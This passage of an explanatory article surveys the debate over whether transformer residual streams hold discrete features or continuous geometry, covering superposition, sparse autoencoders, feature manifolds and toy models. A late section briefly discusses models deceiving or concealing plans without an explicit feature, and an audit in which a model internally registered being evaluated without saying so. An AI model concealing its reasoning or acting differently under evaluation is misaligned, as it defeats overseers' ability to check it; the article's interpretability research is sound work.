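# Discrete Features or Continuous Geometry in Transformer Residual Streams: The Hypotheses, the Tests and the Evidence

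## What is being asked about the residual stream

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given some text, it does arithmetic on lists of numbers to compute a probability for every possible next piece of text. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to establish what those numbers represent and how the arithmetic produces a model's behaviour. Much of this research concerns the residual stream, the list of numbers from which every layer of the network takes its input and to which every layer adds its output. Researchers know exactly how a transformer computes its residual stream but disagree on how to describe what it holds. Some describe it as a sum of separate features, some as a position on a smooth curved surface, and some as a code for symbols and the roles they fill, such as who gave what to whom.

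### What the layers read and write

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and the model carries one vector per token through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96). Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Both compute something from the current vectors and add the result to them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps for layer $\ell$ as

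$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity. The vector at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector into scores for the next token.

The picture of a shared running total comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In its terms, a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Attention modules move information between tokens. Each module has several heads. A head gives a weight to each position in the text so far, takes a weighted average of what it has read from those positions, and writes the result at the current one. An MLP works on one position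 at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a list of numbers that is typically four times as long, passes each entry through a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

Residual stream vectors have hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that if one rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave as before. So there is no particular reason to expect any single entry to stand for something. MLP neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. In the residual stream, researchers therefore look for meaning in directions through the space.

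An activation is the value of the residual stream, or of another internal vector, on a particular input. It is always a vector of real numbers, whether the model is processing a smooth quantity or a yes-or-no fact. A computer stores each number to finite precision, so only finitely many activations are possible, but this doesn't make them easier to describe, because even 512 entries with 256 distinguishable levels each allow $2^{4096}$ activations. The dispute is about the best description of the vector. A good description is short and predicts what the model will do, including after someone alters the activation. Similarly, the voltage of a wire in a digital computer varies continuously, but engineers describe the wire as carrying a 0 or a 1 because the components it feeds respond alike to every voltage within a band. Justifying that description requires examining those components as well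 as measuring the voltage.

### Features, directions and the tools for finding them

The word "feature" has no settled meaning in this literature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that it is used for neurons, directions in activation space and components of circuits, among other things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that it sometimes refers to a part of the model, such as a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Barez and colleagues combine these two senses by defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept's presence and has a causal bearing on it. In the loosest sense, which all sides can accept, a feature is a property or variable that researchers take a model to represent, without specifying what inside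 the model represents it.

The simplest candidate is a direction. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, state the linear representation hypothesis for properties $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_d$ of an input $x$ as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{d} \rho_j(x)\, w_j .$$

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature, such as "is written in French", has its own fixed direction $w_j$, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value. One reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The weak form of the hypothesis covers many features, and the strong form covers all the features that matter.

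A space of $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means storing more than $m$ features in overlapping directions, so that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two on-or-off features in a single dimension. The first feature adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, so $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ the second, except when both are on and cancel, giving $h = 0$ as if neither were on. If each feature is on independently with probability $p$, this failure has probability $p^2$, or one in ten thousand inputs for $p = 0.01$. The nonlinearity is essential because the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Three directions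 in a plane at 120 degrees to one another behave similarly. ReLU perfectly recovers a feature that is on alone, but when all three are equally on, they sum to zero.

Superposition would explain why many neurons are active in unrelated contexts, but such neurons can also occur without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two neurons representing two features along perpendicular directions, rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, even though there is no superposition. Barez and colleagues accordingly describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

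If features do share dimensions, researchers need some way to pull them apart, and the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a separate small network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder computes a long list of coefficients, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{in}} h + b_{\mathrm{in}})$, with more entries than $h$ itself, and its decoder multiplies $z$ by a learned dictionary $D$ whose columns are directions. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

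$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation. The second penalises the sum of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of $D$ usually have to keep unit length, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every coefficient and lengthening every column to compensate, without making anything sparser. Anthropic gives an example in its summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). In a small language model, one neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Dictionary learning split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. Researchers call such features monosemantic because each has one meaning that a person can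 state. However, an SAE's design forces it to output a sparse sum of directions, whatever the model is doing.

Other tools concern what the model does with an activation. A circuit is a small part of the model's computational graph, made up of heads, MLPs or features and their connections, that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) gives the example of a model completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using attention heads that perform operations such as copying. To test a proposed circuit by patching, a researcher runs the model on that text and on a version with "Anna" in place of "Mary", then puts one activation from the second run into the first. If the answer switches to "Anna", that activation caused the change. Steering changes an activation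 in a chosen direction, or along a chosen path, to alter the model's behaviour. For example, Anthropic artificially activated features and saw predictable changes in output.

These tools support claims of different strength, which Shi and colleagues divide into six levels. The weakest claim is that an activation carries some information about a feature. Stronger claims are that researchers have found the feature's actual direction and that intervening on it changes behaviour by the proposed route. The strongest is that an account correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. Barez and colleagues note that even if intervening on a direction steers a model towards or away from refusing a request, that direction may be only part of how the model represents refusal, or one of several ways it does so.

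### Four separate questions

Arguments over whether the residual stream is "discrete" or "continuous" mix at least four questions. One is whether a model has a fixed list of features that two careful researchers would both find. Anthropic called the number of features to learn a "knob" for resolution, because a small dictionary gave a coarse view of the model and a large one gave a finer view. This is compatible with a fixed list, if larger dictionaries pick out more of the features that were already there. It is also compatible with a continuum that researchers can divide into as many features as they choose, like bands in a rainbow.

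Another question is whether a feature takes a few values or a graded range. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding, where a linear classifier can recover whether a discrete property holds ("this token is the word cat"), from value-coding, where a linear readout gives a real number such as an angle or a map coordinate. The nature of the property does not determine which one a network uses. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (2025) examined a model of three-dimensional shapes rather than language. A strongly active feature marked a position as inside a definite region, even though the points lay fairly evenly across space and one would expect features for position to vary smoothly. When the researchers suppressed features, the model's error grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, as one would expect if the features were closer to discrete than continuous.

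Features also differ in how many dimensions they need. An angle needs two, its sine and its cosine, because a single line would put 359 degrees at the opposite end from 0. A city's latitude is also continuous but needs only one. A circle in activation space does not prove that a feature is two-dimensional. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress records of which words occur together in Wikipedia passages, with each word marked as present or absent. The directions for the twelve months formed a ring because January occurs more often with February and December than with August. The ring consists of twelve on-or-off features, and the network's input included no continuous variable for the time of year.

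*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a language model tracks the number of characters so far in a line of text. It found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, with wider ranges at higher counts. The count is a graded quantity carried by discrete features, so one can either list the ten features or describe a single curve along which the count moves and treat the features as markers on it. The same family of features appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, but some of its members split, so the list of ten is not obviously the right one.

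The remaining question is whether the computation uses variables, with rules that work for any value those variables take. A model that completes the sentence about Mary and John might copy whichever name is in the relevant place, including one that never appeared in its training data, or it might rely on many separate associations among familiar names. This question is separate from whether the features are graded. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the relative position of two American cities, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Subtracting one city's coordinates from the other's gives the answer for any pair, and this rule has two variables with continuous values. A lookup table could also give the answers for the 1,000 cities in the data, with one entry for each of the 999,000 ordered pairs, but it would be discrete and contain no variables.

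The vocabulary of symbols, variables and rules comes from an older dispute about the mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the classical theory as treating the mind as something like a digital computer processing a symbolic language. Connectionists instead proposed networks of simple units that pass numerical activity along weighted connections. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the two differ in structure. In a classical machine, the expression A&B contains A as a part, and a rule that turns anything of the form P&Q into P applies to it because of that form. In a connectionist network, a node labelled "A&B" may excite a node labelled "A", but neither is part of the other and the labels have no effect on what the network does. They argued that thought must have classical structure because nobody can think that John loves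 the girl without also being able to think that the girl loves John. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Smolensky held that the real computation is numerical and happens below the level of concepts, with many soft constraints acting at once. Hard rules can describe the resulting competence at a higher level, but actual performance typically deviates from them. Smolensky later developed tensor product representations, which store symbols together with their roles in one vector. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already granted that a network can implement a symbolic machine, so the fact that a transformer computes with vectors does not settle the dispute. Boleda argues that language models combine the two, with much of grammar in near-discrete form and word meaning in a more graded one.

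## The rival hypotheses and what each one rules out

Nearly all researchers in the field accept that language models store some features as directions, but they disagree about whether directions account for everything that matters. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) separated several claims that researchers had often treated as one.

### Three claims about directions

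Smith calls a direction in activation space an "atom" and uses "feature" for the property an atom might represent. The weak linear representation hypothesis is that some or many features have atoms, and the strong one is that all or the vast majority do. Monosemanticity is the further assumption that a person can understand each atom without knowing the rest of the network.

The strong hypothesis does not imply monosemanticity. A network might compute only with atoms, many of which represent things people have no word for. Conversely, every variable might make sense to people but take a more complicated form than a direction. Only the strong hypothesis and monosemanticity together imply that a long enough list of labelled atoms would completely describe a model. Smith suspected that many researchers held nuanced views but used methods that relied on this combination. For example, researchers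 often judge a sparse autoencoder by how many of its atoms they can explain from the passages that activate them.

Smith thought the weak hypothesis already had good support. In an experiment typical of the evidence, described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2024, Jack Lindsey trained a sparse autoencoder on a four-layer transformer, took inputs on which a feature was active, and either removed or doubled the feature. These changes generally harmed the model's predictions more than control changes of the same size did. So the feature directions have a special influence on what the model computes, but the experiment does not test whether anything else does too.

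### The case against the strong forms

Monosemanticity assumes that some concepts are simple, but it is hard to say which. "Dog" may be one concept or a compound of all the breeds, and a network might have an atom for dogs, one for greyhounds, or both. Compounds can also lengthen a list of atoms without improving it. Smith imagines a model that represents coloured shapes with three atoms for colours and three for shapes. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity could instead learn nine atoms, one for each combination, such as "red circle". If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have unit length, the sparsity penalty for a red circle is 2 with separate atoms (1 for each) but only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ with a combined one. Training would therefore favour the nine combined atoms, which would obscure that colour and shape vary separately.

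An atom can also have a clear function but no meaning that anyone could read off from the text. A program that repeats a step five times keeps a counter, which need not correspond to anything in the program's input or output. One understands the counter by understanding the loop. Smith did not claim to have found such variables in a residual stream, but thought it would be surprising if a transformer had none. A milder version of the problem had turned up in the small Pythia language models. In a circuit for relative clauses, several sparse autoencoder features seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the passages that most strongly activated them suggested something narrower. Someone labelling the features from those passages would have missed their role in the circuit.

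The objection to the strong hypothesis itself comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A spreadsheet cell containing a price represents the price explicitly, because one part of the system stands for it. A system represents something tacitly when it behaves as if it knows it but no part of the system stands for it. Smith's example is a chess player who knows how knights move. The player may well have an internal picture of the board, but choosing a move on that board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board. If using each representation required consulting another, the chain would never end, so some machinery must act correctly without consulting one. The rule for knights may exist only in that machinery.

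The chess program AlphaZero is a more extreme example. It may choose one move over another because, across the many continuations it searched, that move led to better results on average. The program explicitly records its choice but may not represent the reasons anywhere. Smith used this example to show that competence does not require an explicit representation of everything behind it, but did not expect to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

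The same regress threatens explanations that appeal to the meaning of a feature. Suppose a model recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature". That label would fit a feature that responds only to the letters of the alphabet or one that also responds to grammar. In a later review of the essay, Smith went further and argued that if a model understands a concept by activating a feature, one still has to explain how the feature understands it. Smith now thought this had probably always been fatal to versions of the strong hypothesis that include monosemanticity, and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. Smith found it more defensible, though still doubtful, to claim that atoms are the main internal format without promising that people can interpret them.

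The regress argument shows that a list of features would not explain how a model computes them. Whether it also refutes the strong hypothesis depends on what that hypothesis covers. A defender can agree that the weights' computation is tacit and still hold that everything the layers pass to one another consists of atoms. Refuting that claim would require something in the activations that affects later layers and does not break down into atoms.

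### Olah's defence and the additive model

Curved features look like such a counterexample. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found days and months arranged in circles in real models, and so generalised the definition of a feature to more than one dimension. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, replied in the company's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*. He conceded that the team's earlier definition had conflated two ideas, that each feature has one dimension and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. In his view, only the second mattered much. It means that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature's vector changes how intensely the feature is present. Most existing methods would need little change if some features turned out to have several dimensions, he wrote, but the field would be "back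 to the drawing board" if features did not add and scale.

One can write a model of this kind as

$$h(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(x)\,\gamma_i\big(\theta_i(x)\big) + \varepsilon(x).$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon$ is what the model leaves unexplained. Each feature $i$ has an intensity $s_i(x)$, which is zero on most inputs, and a value $\theta_i(x)$, such as a time of the week. The function $\gamma_i$ maps this value to a point on a curve or surface in activation space called the feature manifold. For a circle, $\gamma_i(\theta) = u\cos\theta + v\sin\theta$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular vectors of equal length. The activation is thus an additive mixture of points on manifolds.

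The linear hypothesis is the special case where every manifold is a single point. Then $\gamma_i$ always returns the same vector $w_i$, and apart from the constant and the error, the formula becomes a sum of scaled directions, $\sum_i s_i(x)\,w_i$. (If a property can be negative, $s_i$ can be too.) Any activation that fits the linear hypothesis therefore also fits the additive model, but finding a circle refutes only the linear hypothesis.

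Under the additive model, if the language of a text and the day of the week are separate features, changing Tuesday to Wednesday should shift the activation by the same vector in French as in English, provided the intensity is the same. A shift that depended on the language would count against treating them as separate features. Scaling also restricts the shape of the manifolds. Olah pictures each point on a manifold as lying on a ray from zero. Distance along the ray gives the intensity, so a change of meaning must be a change of angle. If distance also gave a city's latitude, Oslo (60 degrees north) at half intensity would look the same as Cairo (30 degrees north) at full intensity.

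Each ray behaves like a one-dimensional feature, so the directions researchers have already found can be real even if the underlying feature is a curve. Someone who looks for "Tuesday" will find a direction for it, but a continuous manifold has infinitely many such directions, and none of them need be special. Olah suggested looking at what lies between the known directions. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for one continuous feature rather than seven separate features that tend to occur in similar contexts.

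The interpretability company Goodfire considers the curves much more important. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by its researchers, describes a small model trained to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley. The model's activations for different car positions formed a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the predicted car moved smoothly up and down the hill. Moving it along a straight line between two positions produced garbled images, and sometimes the line crossed another part of the curve and the predicted car jumped to the corresponding position. Goodfire concludes that networks often do not represent the world as linear directions. This is compatible with Olah's defence, because Goodfire uses "linear" to mean one direction per concept with length as intensity, and a circle is not linear by that definition. The car experiment shows that adding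 a straight steering vector can fail for a quantity as simple as position, though in a model far smaller and simpler than a language model.

Goodfire also objects to how sparse autoencoders represent curves. In one language model, words ending in sounds like "-ore" lay on a curve running from perfect rhymes such as "door" through "car" to poor ones such as "wire". A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the curve from 23 features, whose automatic labels included words beginning with "Port", the names of parties in legal opinions, and descriptions of triangles. Nearly every label looks like a description of a plausible monosemantic feature, but none mentions rhyme.

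### How many features fit

The strong hypothesis would fail for lack of space if a residual stream could not hold enough directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out the limits. They separate linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum $h = \sum_j z_j a_j$ of the features' vectors, from linear accessibility, where one can also read off each value $z_i$ with a dot product. For some probe vector $b_i$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$, accessibility requires

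$$|\langle b_i, h\rangle - z_i| < \epsilon .$$

Let $m$ be the number of dimensions, $N$ the number of features and $k$ the largest number of features active at once. With linear representation alone, $m = O(k \log(N/k))$ dimensions are enough, where $O$ means "at most a constant times". This classical result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Its decoder considers every combination of feature values that would produce $h$ and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is not something a layer can do with a dot product. For linear accessibility Garg and colleagues proved that

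$$m = O_\epsilon(k^2 \log N) \ \text{ is enough, and } \ m = \Omega_\epsilon\!\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{N}{k}\right) \ \text{ is necessary,}$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times", the constants depend on $\epsilon$, and the lower bound requires that $\epsilon$ is not too small for the given $k$ and $N$.

The factor $k^2$ comes from interference. Substituting the sum for $h$ gives $\langle b_i, h\rangle = \sum_j z_j \langle b_i, a_j\rangle$, so every other active feature whose vector overlaps with the probe adds an error. With $k$ features active and no value larger than 1, the total error stays below $\epsilon$ if each overlap is below $\epsilon/k$. Random directions have overlaps of roughly $\sqrt{(\log N)/m}$, so keeping them below $\epsilon/k$ requires $m$ to be around $k^2 (\log N)/\epsilon^2$.

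A network can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles $\log N$, while going from 10 active features to 100 multiplies the sufficient number of dimensions by 100. Adding a bias and an activation function to each probe does not help much. The proofs also show that two features can have strongly overlapping vectors, as long as each vector is nearly perpendicular to the other feature's probe. A feature can therefore have one direction for writing and another for reading, so it may be a mistake to look for a single true direction.

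Curves fit this scheme less neatly, because neighbouring points on a smooth curve are nearly parallel and must interfere. Olah suspected that models bend curves into extra dimensions, which makes neighbouring points easier to distinguish. If so, a researcher who sees a clean circle in two dimensions and dismisses the other dimensions as noise may be discarding part of the feature.

These bounds show that superposition is possible, but several researchers now doubt how much occurs. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its standard examples. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, had seemed interpretable, but 99 to 100 per cent of them are when the architecture is improved and the size and training data are kept the same. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked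 at what neurons in language models add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password cracker called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it adds "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also found that neurons in language models are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

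If this view is right, the network's own neurons could replace the learned dictionary. The neurons would still form a discrete list, since each one writes a fixed vector scaled by its activity. Curves would still be possible, because many neurons could each write one stretch of a curve.

### Seven days on a circle

A small invented example shows how far two descriptions can agree before any test separates them. Place the days of the week at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, with Monday as day 0, so that day $k$ is at

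$$p_k = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 6.$$

The task is to take a day and a number $n$ from 0 to 6 and return the day that comes $n$ days later.

In the discrete description, the circle holds seven atoms, one pointing at each day. To detect a day, take the dot product of the activation with that day's atom, subtract 0.62 (the overlap between adjacent days, $\cos(2\pi/7)$), replace a negative result with zero, and divide by 0.38. The result is 1 on the right day and 0 on the other six. A table with 49 entries, one for each pair of a day and a number, then gives the answer. In the continuous description there is one variable, the angle $\theta$, and one rule, which is to rotate by $\phi = 2\pi n/7$:

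$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos(\theta+\phi)\\ \sin(\theta+\phi)\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\phi & -\sin\phi\\ \sin\phi & \cos\phi\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta\\ \sin\theta\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both descriptions fit the seven activations exactly and get all 49 answers right, so more measurements of ordinary weekdays would not help to choose between them. A test has to give the later layers an activation that no ordinary weekday produces.

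The average of Monday and Tuesday is a point at radius 0.90. The detectors for Monday and Tuesday each return 0.5 there, while the angle corresponds to midnight between the two days. These two readings might be hard to tell apart from the model's output. The average of Monday and Thursday, three days apart, is a much better test. It is at radius 0.22 and points between Tuesday and Wednesday. A model that used only the angle would act as if it were the night between Tuesday and Wednesday. In a model with the seven detectors, all of them would return zero, and the model would act as if no day had been mentioned. If each day had its own perpendicular direction instead, the average of any two days would have length 0.71 and contain half of each.

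Deletion gives another test. Setting the coefficient of the Tuesday atom to zero disrupts Tuesday and leaves the other six days intact. Deleting the vertical axis leaves each day with only its cosine, so Tuesday coincides with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday, and only Monday can still be identified. The first deletion must change only the atom's coefficient, because removing the whole direction in which Tuesday lies would also disturb the other days.

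The descriptions also differ on cases missing from the training data. If the data omitted "four days after Saturday", a table would have a blank entry and the model would have to guess, while a rotation would give Wednesday. The table also has no entry for thirty-six hours after noon on Monday, but a rotation by one and a half steps gives midnight at the end of Tuesday. Extending the table to every hour of the week, with 168 atoms and 28,224 entries, would cover this case. But a model would need examples of most of those entries to learn the table, and could learn the rotation from far fewer.

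### When a hypothesis cannot fail

Supporters of the discrete description can always save it from contrary evidence by enlarging the table, so it rules something out only if they limit the table's size. The linear hypothesis in general also rules something out only if its supporters specify what they mean by it. Victor Veitch set out to decide whether it was true but ended up trying to work out what it meant. In the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch calls it "folk wisdom" and counts at least three distinct meanings in the literature.

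The one-dimensional hypothesis is true of any structure if "feature" is defined loosely enough. Every point on the circle of days is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical direction, each scaled by some number. If those two directions count as features, the circle fits the hypothesis, but so does a spiral or a cloud of random points. The hypothesis rules something out only if each atom must have its own function in the network. Smith gave this definition when readers of the essay pressed for one, and said that a structure would count against the strong hypothesis if it clearly serves some purpose in the model's algorithm and cannot usefully be broken down into such atoms.

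An unlimited dictionary causes the same problem. Smith credits Leo Gao of OpenAI with observing that a sparse autoencoder of unlimited width could learn one atom for each data point. It would then reconstruct each training point perfectly with a single active atom, even if the data were random numbers. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence for discrete features unless the number of atoms is limited and the autoencoder is tested on new data.

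The dictionary size needed for a given error is more informative. If $N$ atoms are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1 and each point uses its nearest atom, the largest error is $2\sin(\pi/2N)$. This is 0.45 for seven atoms and 0.03 for a hundred, and it keeps shrinking as the dictionary grows. If the activation instead took only seven values, one for each day, the error would reach zero at seven atoms. If the activation is the sum of two circles with independent angles, then at a hundred atoms per circle a dictionary needs 200 atoms to cover the circles separately, but 10,000 if each atom represents a pair of positions. As with the coloured shapes, a dictionary can therefore keep growing without capturing anything new.

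Curved-geometry hypotheses also need limits. The additive model fits any data if it may use a single manifold that fills the whole activation space, so it is informative only if its manifolds have few dimensions and can vary separately. *Notes on Geometry Papers* explains that Engels and colleagues added such a condition, counting a feature with several dimensions only if it cannot be broken down into smaller features. Claims of tacit representation can also become empty, because a failure to find an atom may only mean that the search was poor. Olah thought that many features were simply too rare to find. A sparse autoencoder with 13 million features had some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude also had information about small coffee shops there, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features. Smith replied that this kind of argument assumes the point in dispute, that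 a model can have information about a coffee shop only by having a feature for it.

A theory can be useful before anyone knows whether it is true. In the April edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Tom Henighan compared superposition to caloric, a fluid once thought to carry heat. Caloric does not exist, but Sadi Carnot used it in the analysis of steam engines that led to the second law of thermodynamics.

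### What depends on the answer

The strong hypothesis matters most for a plan to make AI safe by listing all of a model's features and checking each one. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the broader hope that a catalogue of interpretable features would let people understand and even control neural networks. A complete catalogue would include any feature for deception or a dangerous goal if every relevant property had an atom with a stable meaning. But if some properties are tacit, a model could deceive people without having an atom for deception. Smith compares this with animals whose many separate habits make them behave as though they were trying to maximise their number of descendants, even though they don't represent that aim anywhere.

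The weak hypothesis is enough for finding particular dangers. A researcher who finds a direction that makes a model conceal its plans has learned something important, whatever else the model contains. But declaring a model safe because nothing on a list of its features looks dangerous is justified only if the strong hypothesis and monosemanticity both hold and the list is complete.

Two of the leading interpretability teams have since moved away from seeking complete accounts of models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Smith co-wrote, announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions they could measure. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team, which had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into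 interpretable components, now favoured work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The reasons were largely practical. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people learn less from reading what it writes. The team also needed to investigate incidents of unwanted behaviour. These changes do not refute the strong hypothesis, but Anthropic's team is no longer waiting for a full decomposition before doing nearer-term safety work.

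Some newer tools can be used without assuming a particular format for activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in ordinary text and another to rebuild the activation from the description. This method needs no list of atoms or map of manifolds. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other means.

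### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives the predictions of four positions, stated specifically enough to be proved false. The weak linear hypothesis has no column because it predicts only that some features will behave like atoms, and many already do. Monosemanticity adds to the atoms column the prediction that a label based on the texts that activate an atom will also describe what the atom does in every circuit. The symbols column is based on the assumption that a model stores each symbol together with its role, so that John the giver and John the receiver have different vectors built from the same parts.

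| Kind of test | Strong linear hypothesis: a fixed list of atoms | Feature manifolds | Symbols and roles | Tacit representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train larger dictionaries | The same atoms return and the list stops growing | Atoms keep splitting into shorter stretches of the same curve | Atoms for pairs of symbol and role multiply, but all come from two short lists | Some abilities never acquire an atom |
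| Average two activations | Later layers respond to a weaker mixture of both features | Nearby values give a value in between; distant ones leave the curve and may garble the output | Later layers treat the result as one symbol or the other, with a sharp switch | No general prediction |
| Delete one unit | Removing an atom harms one feature | Removing an axis blurs many values | Removing a role's contents harms that role and spares the others | No small deletion removes the ability cleanly |
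| Steer the model | Adding a fixed direction works from any starting point | Following the curve works better than a straight line | Replacing a symbol changes every answer that depends on its role | Changing a direction associated with the ability has little effect |
| Try unseen combinations | The model succeeds where the effects of separate features add up | The model succeeds at new values along the curve | The model succeeds with any symbol in any role, including new ones | Success depends on which habits the model has learned |
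| Test a circuit account | Interactions among listed atoms predict the output | Movements along manifolds predict the output | Rules over variables predict the output, whatever the values | Only a description of the whole mechanism predicts the output |

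## Small networks whose true features are known

A language model's true features are unknown, so a proposed list of them cannot be checked against the right answer. When experimenters train a small network on artificial data, they choose the features, or the process that generates the data, in advance. Such experiments show what kinds of encoding training can produce, and which plots and measurements would mislead someone without that knowledge.

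### Sparse features packed as polytopes

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compress a list of $n$ features into fewer than $n$ dimensions and rebuild it. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. With $x$ for the list of features and $m$ for the number of dimensions, the network computes

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

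Column $w_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction for feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error, counting errors on important features more heavily.

The results depended on how often the features were active. Given five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were always active put the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

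These shapes arise because ReLU removes negative overlaps, so that, as with two features in one dimension, opposite directions cause no error until both features are on. A slightly negative bias removes small positive overlaps too. For equally important features, what remains resembles the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel one another would arrange themselves on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature receives as

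$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. This share is 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle, 3/4 in a tetrahedron and 2/5 in a pentagon. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the measured shares clustered at such fractions. Some features may get no share at all. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) separates full representation, where the network stores every feature, from partial representation, where directions already overlap but the network still sacrifices some features.

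None of this tests the linear hypothesis, because the encoder is a matrix and the network could only store features as directions. The experiment could only show how training arranges those directions. Elhage and colleagues also thought there was a good chance that the neat geometry was partly peculiar to their model, since most of its features were independent, unlike words in real text. When they made pairs of features switch on together, the network tended to put the two directions at right angles. If there was no room for that, it placed them side by side, and with still less room it merged them into one direction.

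### Words that occur together

Prieto and colleagues kept this design but replaced the artificial features with words. Each input has 10,000 entries, one for each of the most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the". An entry is 1 if the word appears anywhere in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and 0 if it does not. The true features are therefore 10,000 yes-or-no facts, but their correlations are those of real text. If $f_j$ is the entry for word $j$, the network's output for word $i$ is

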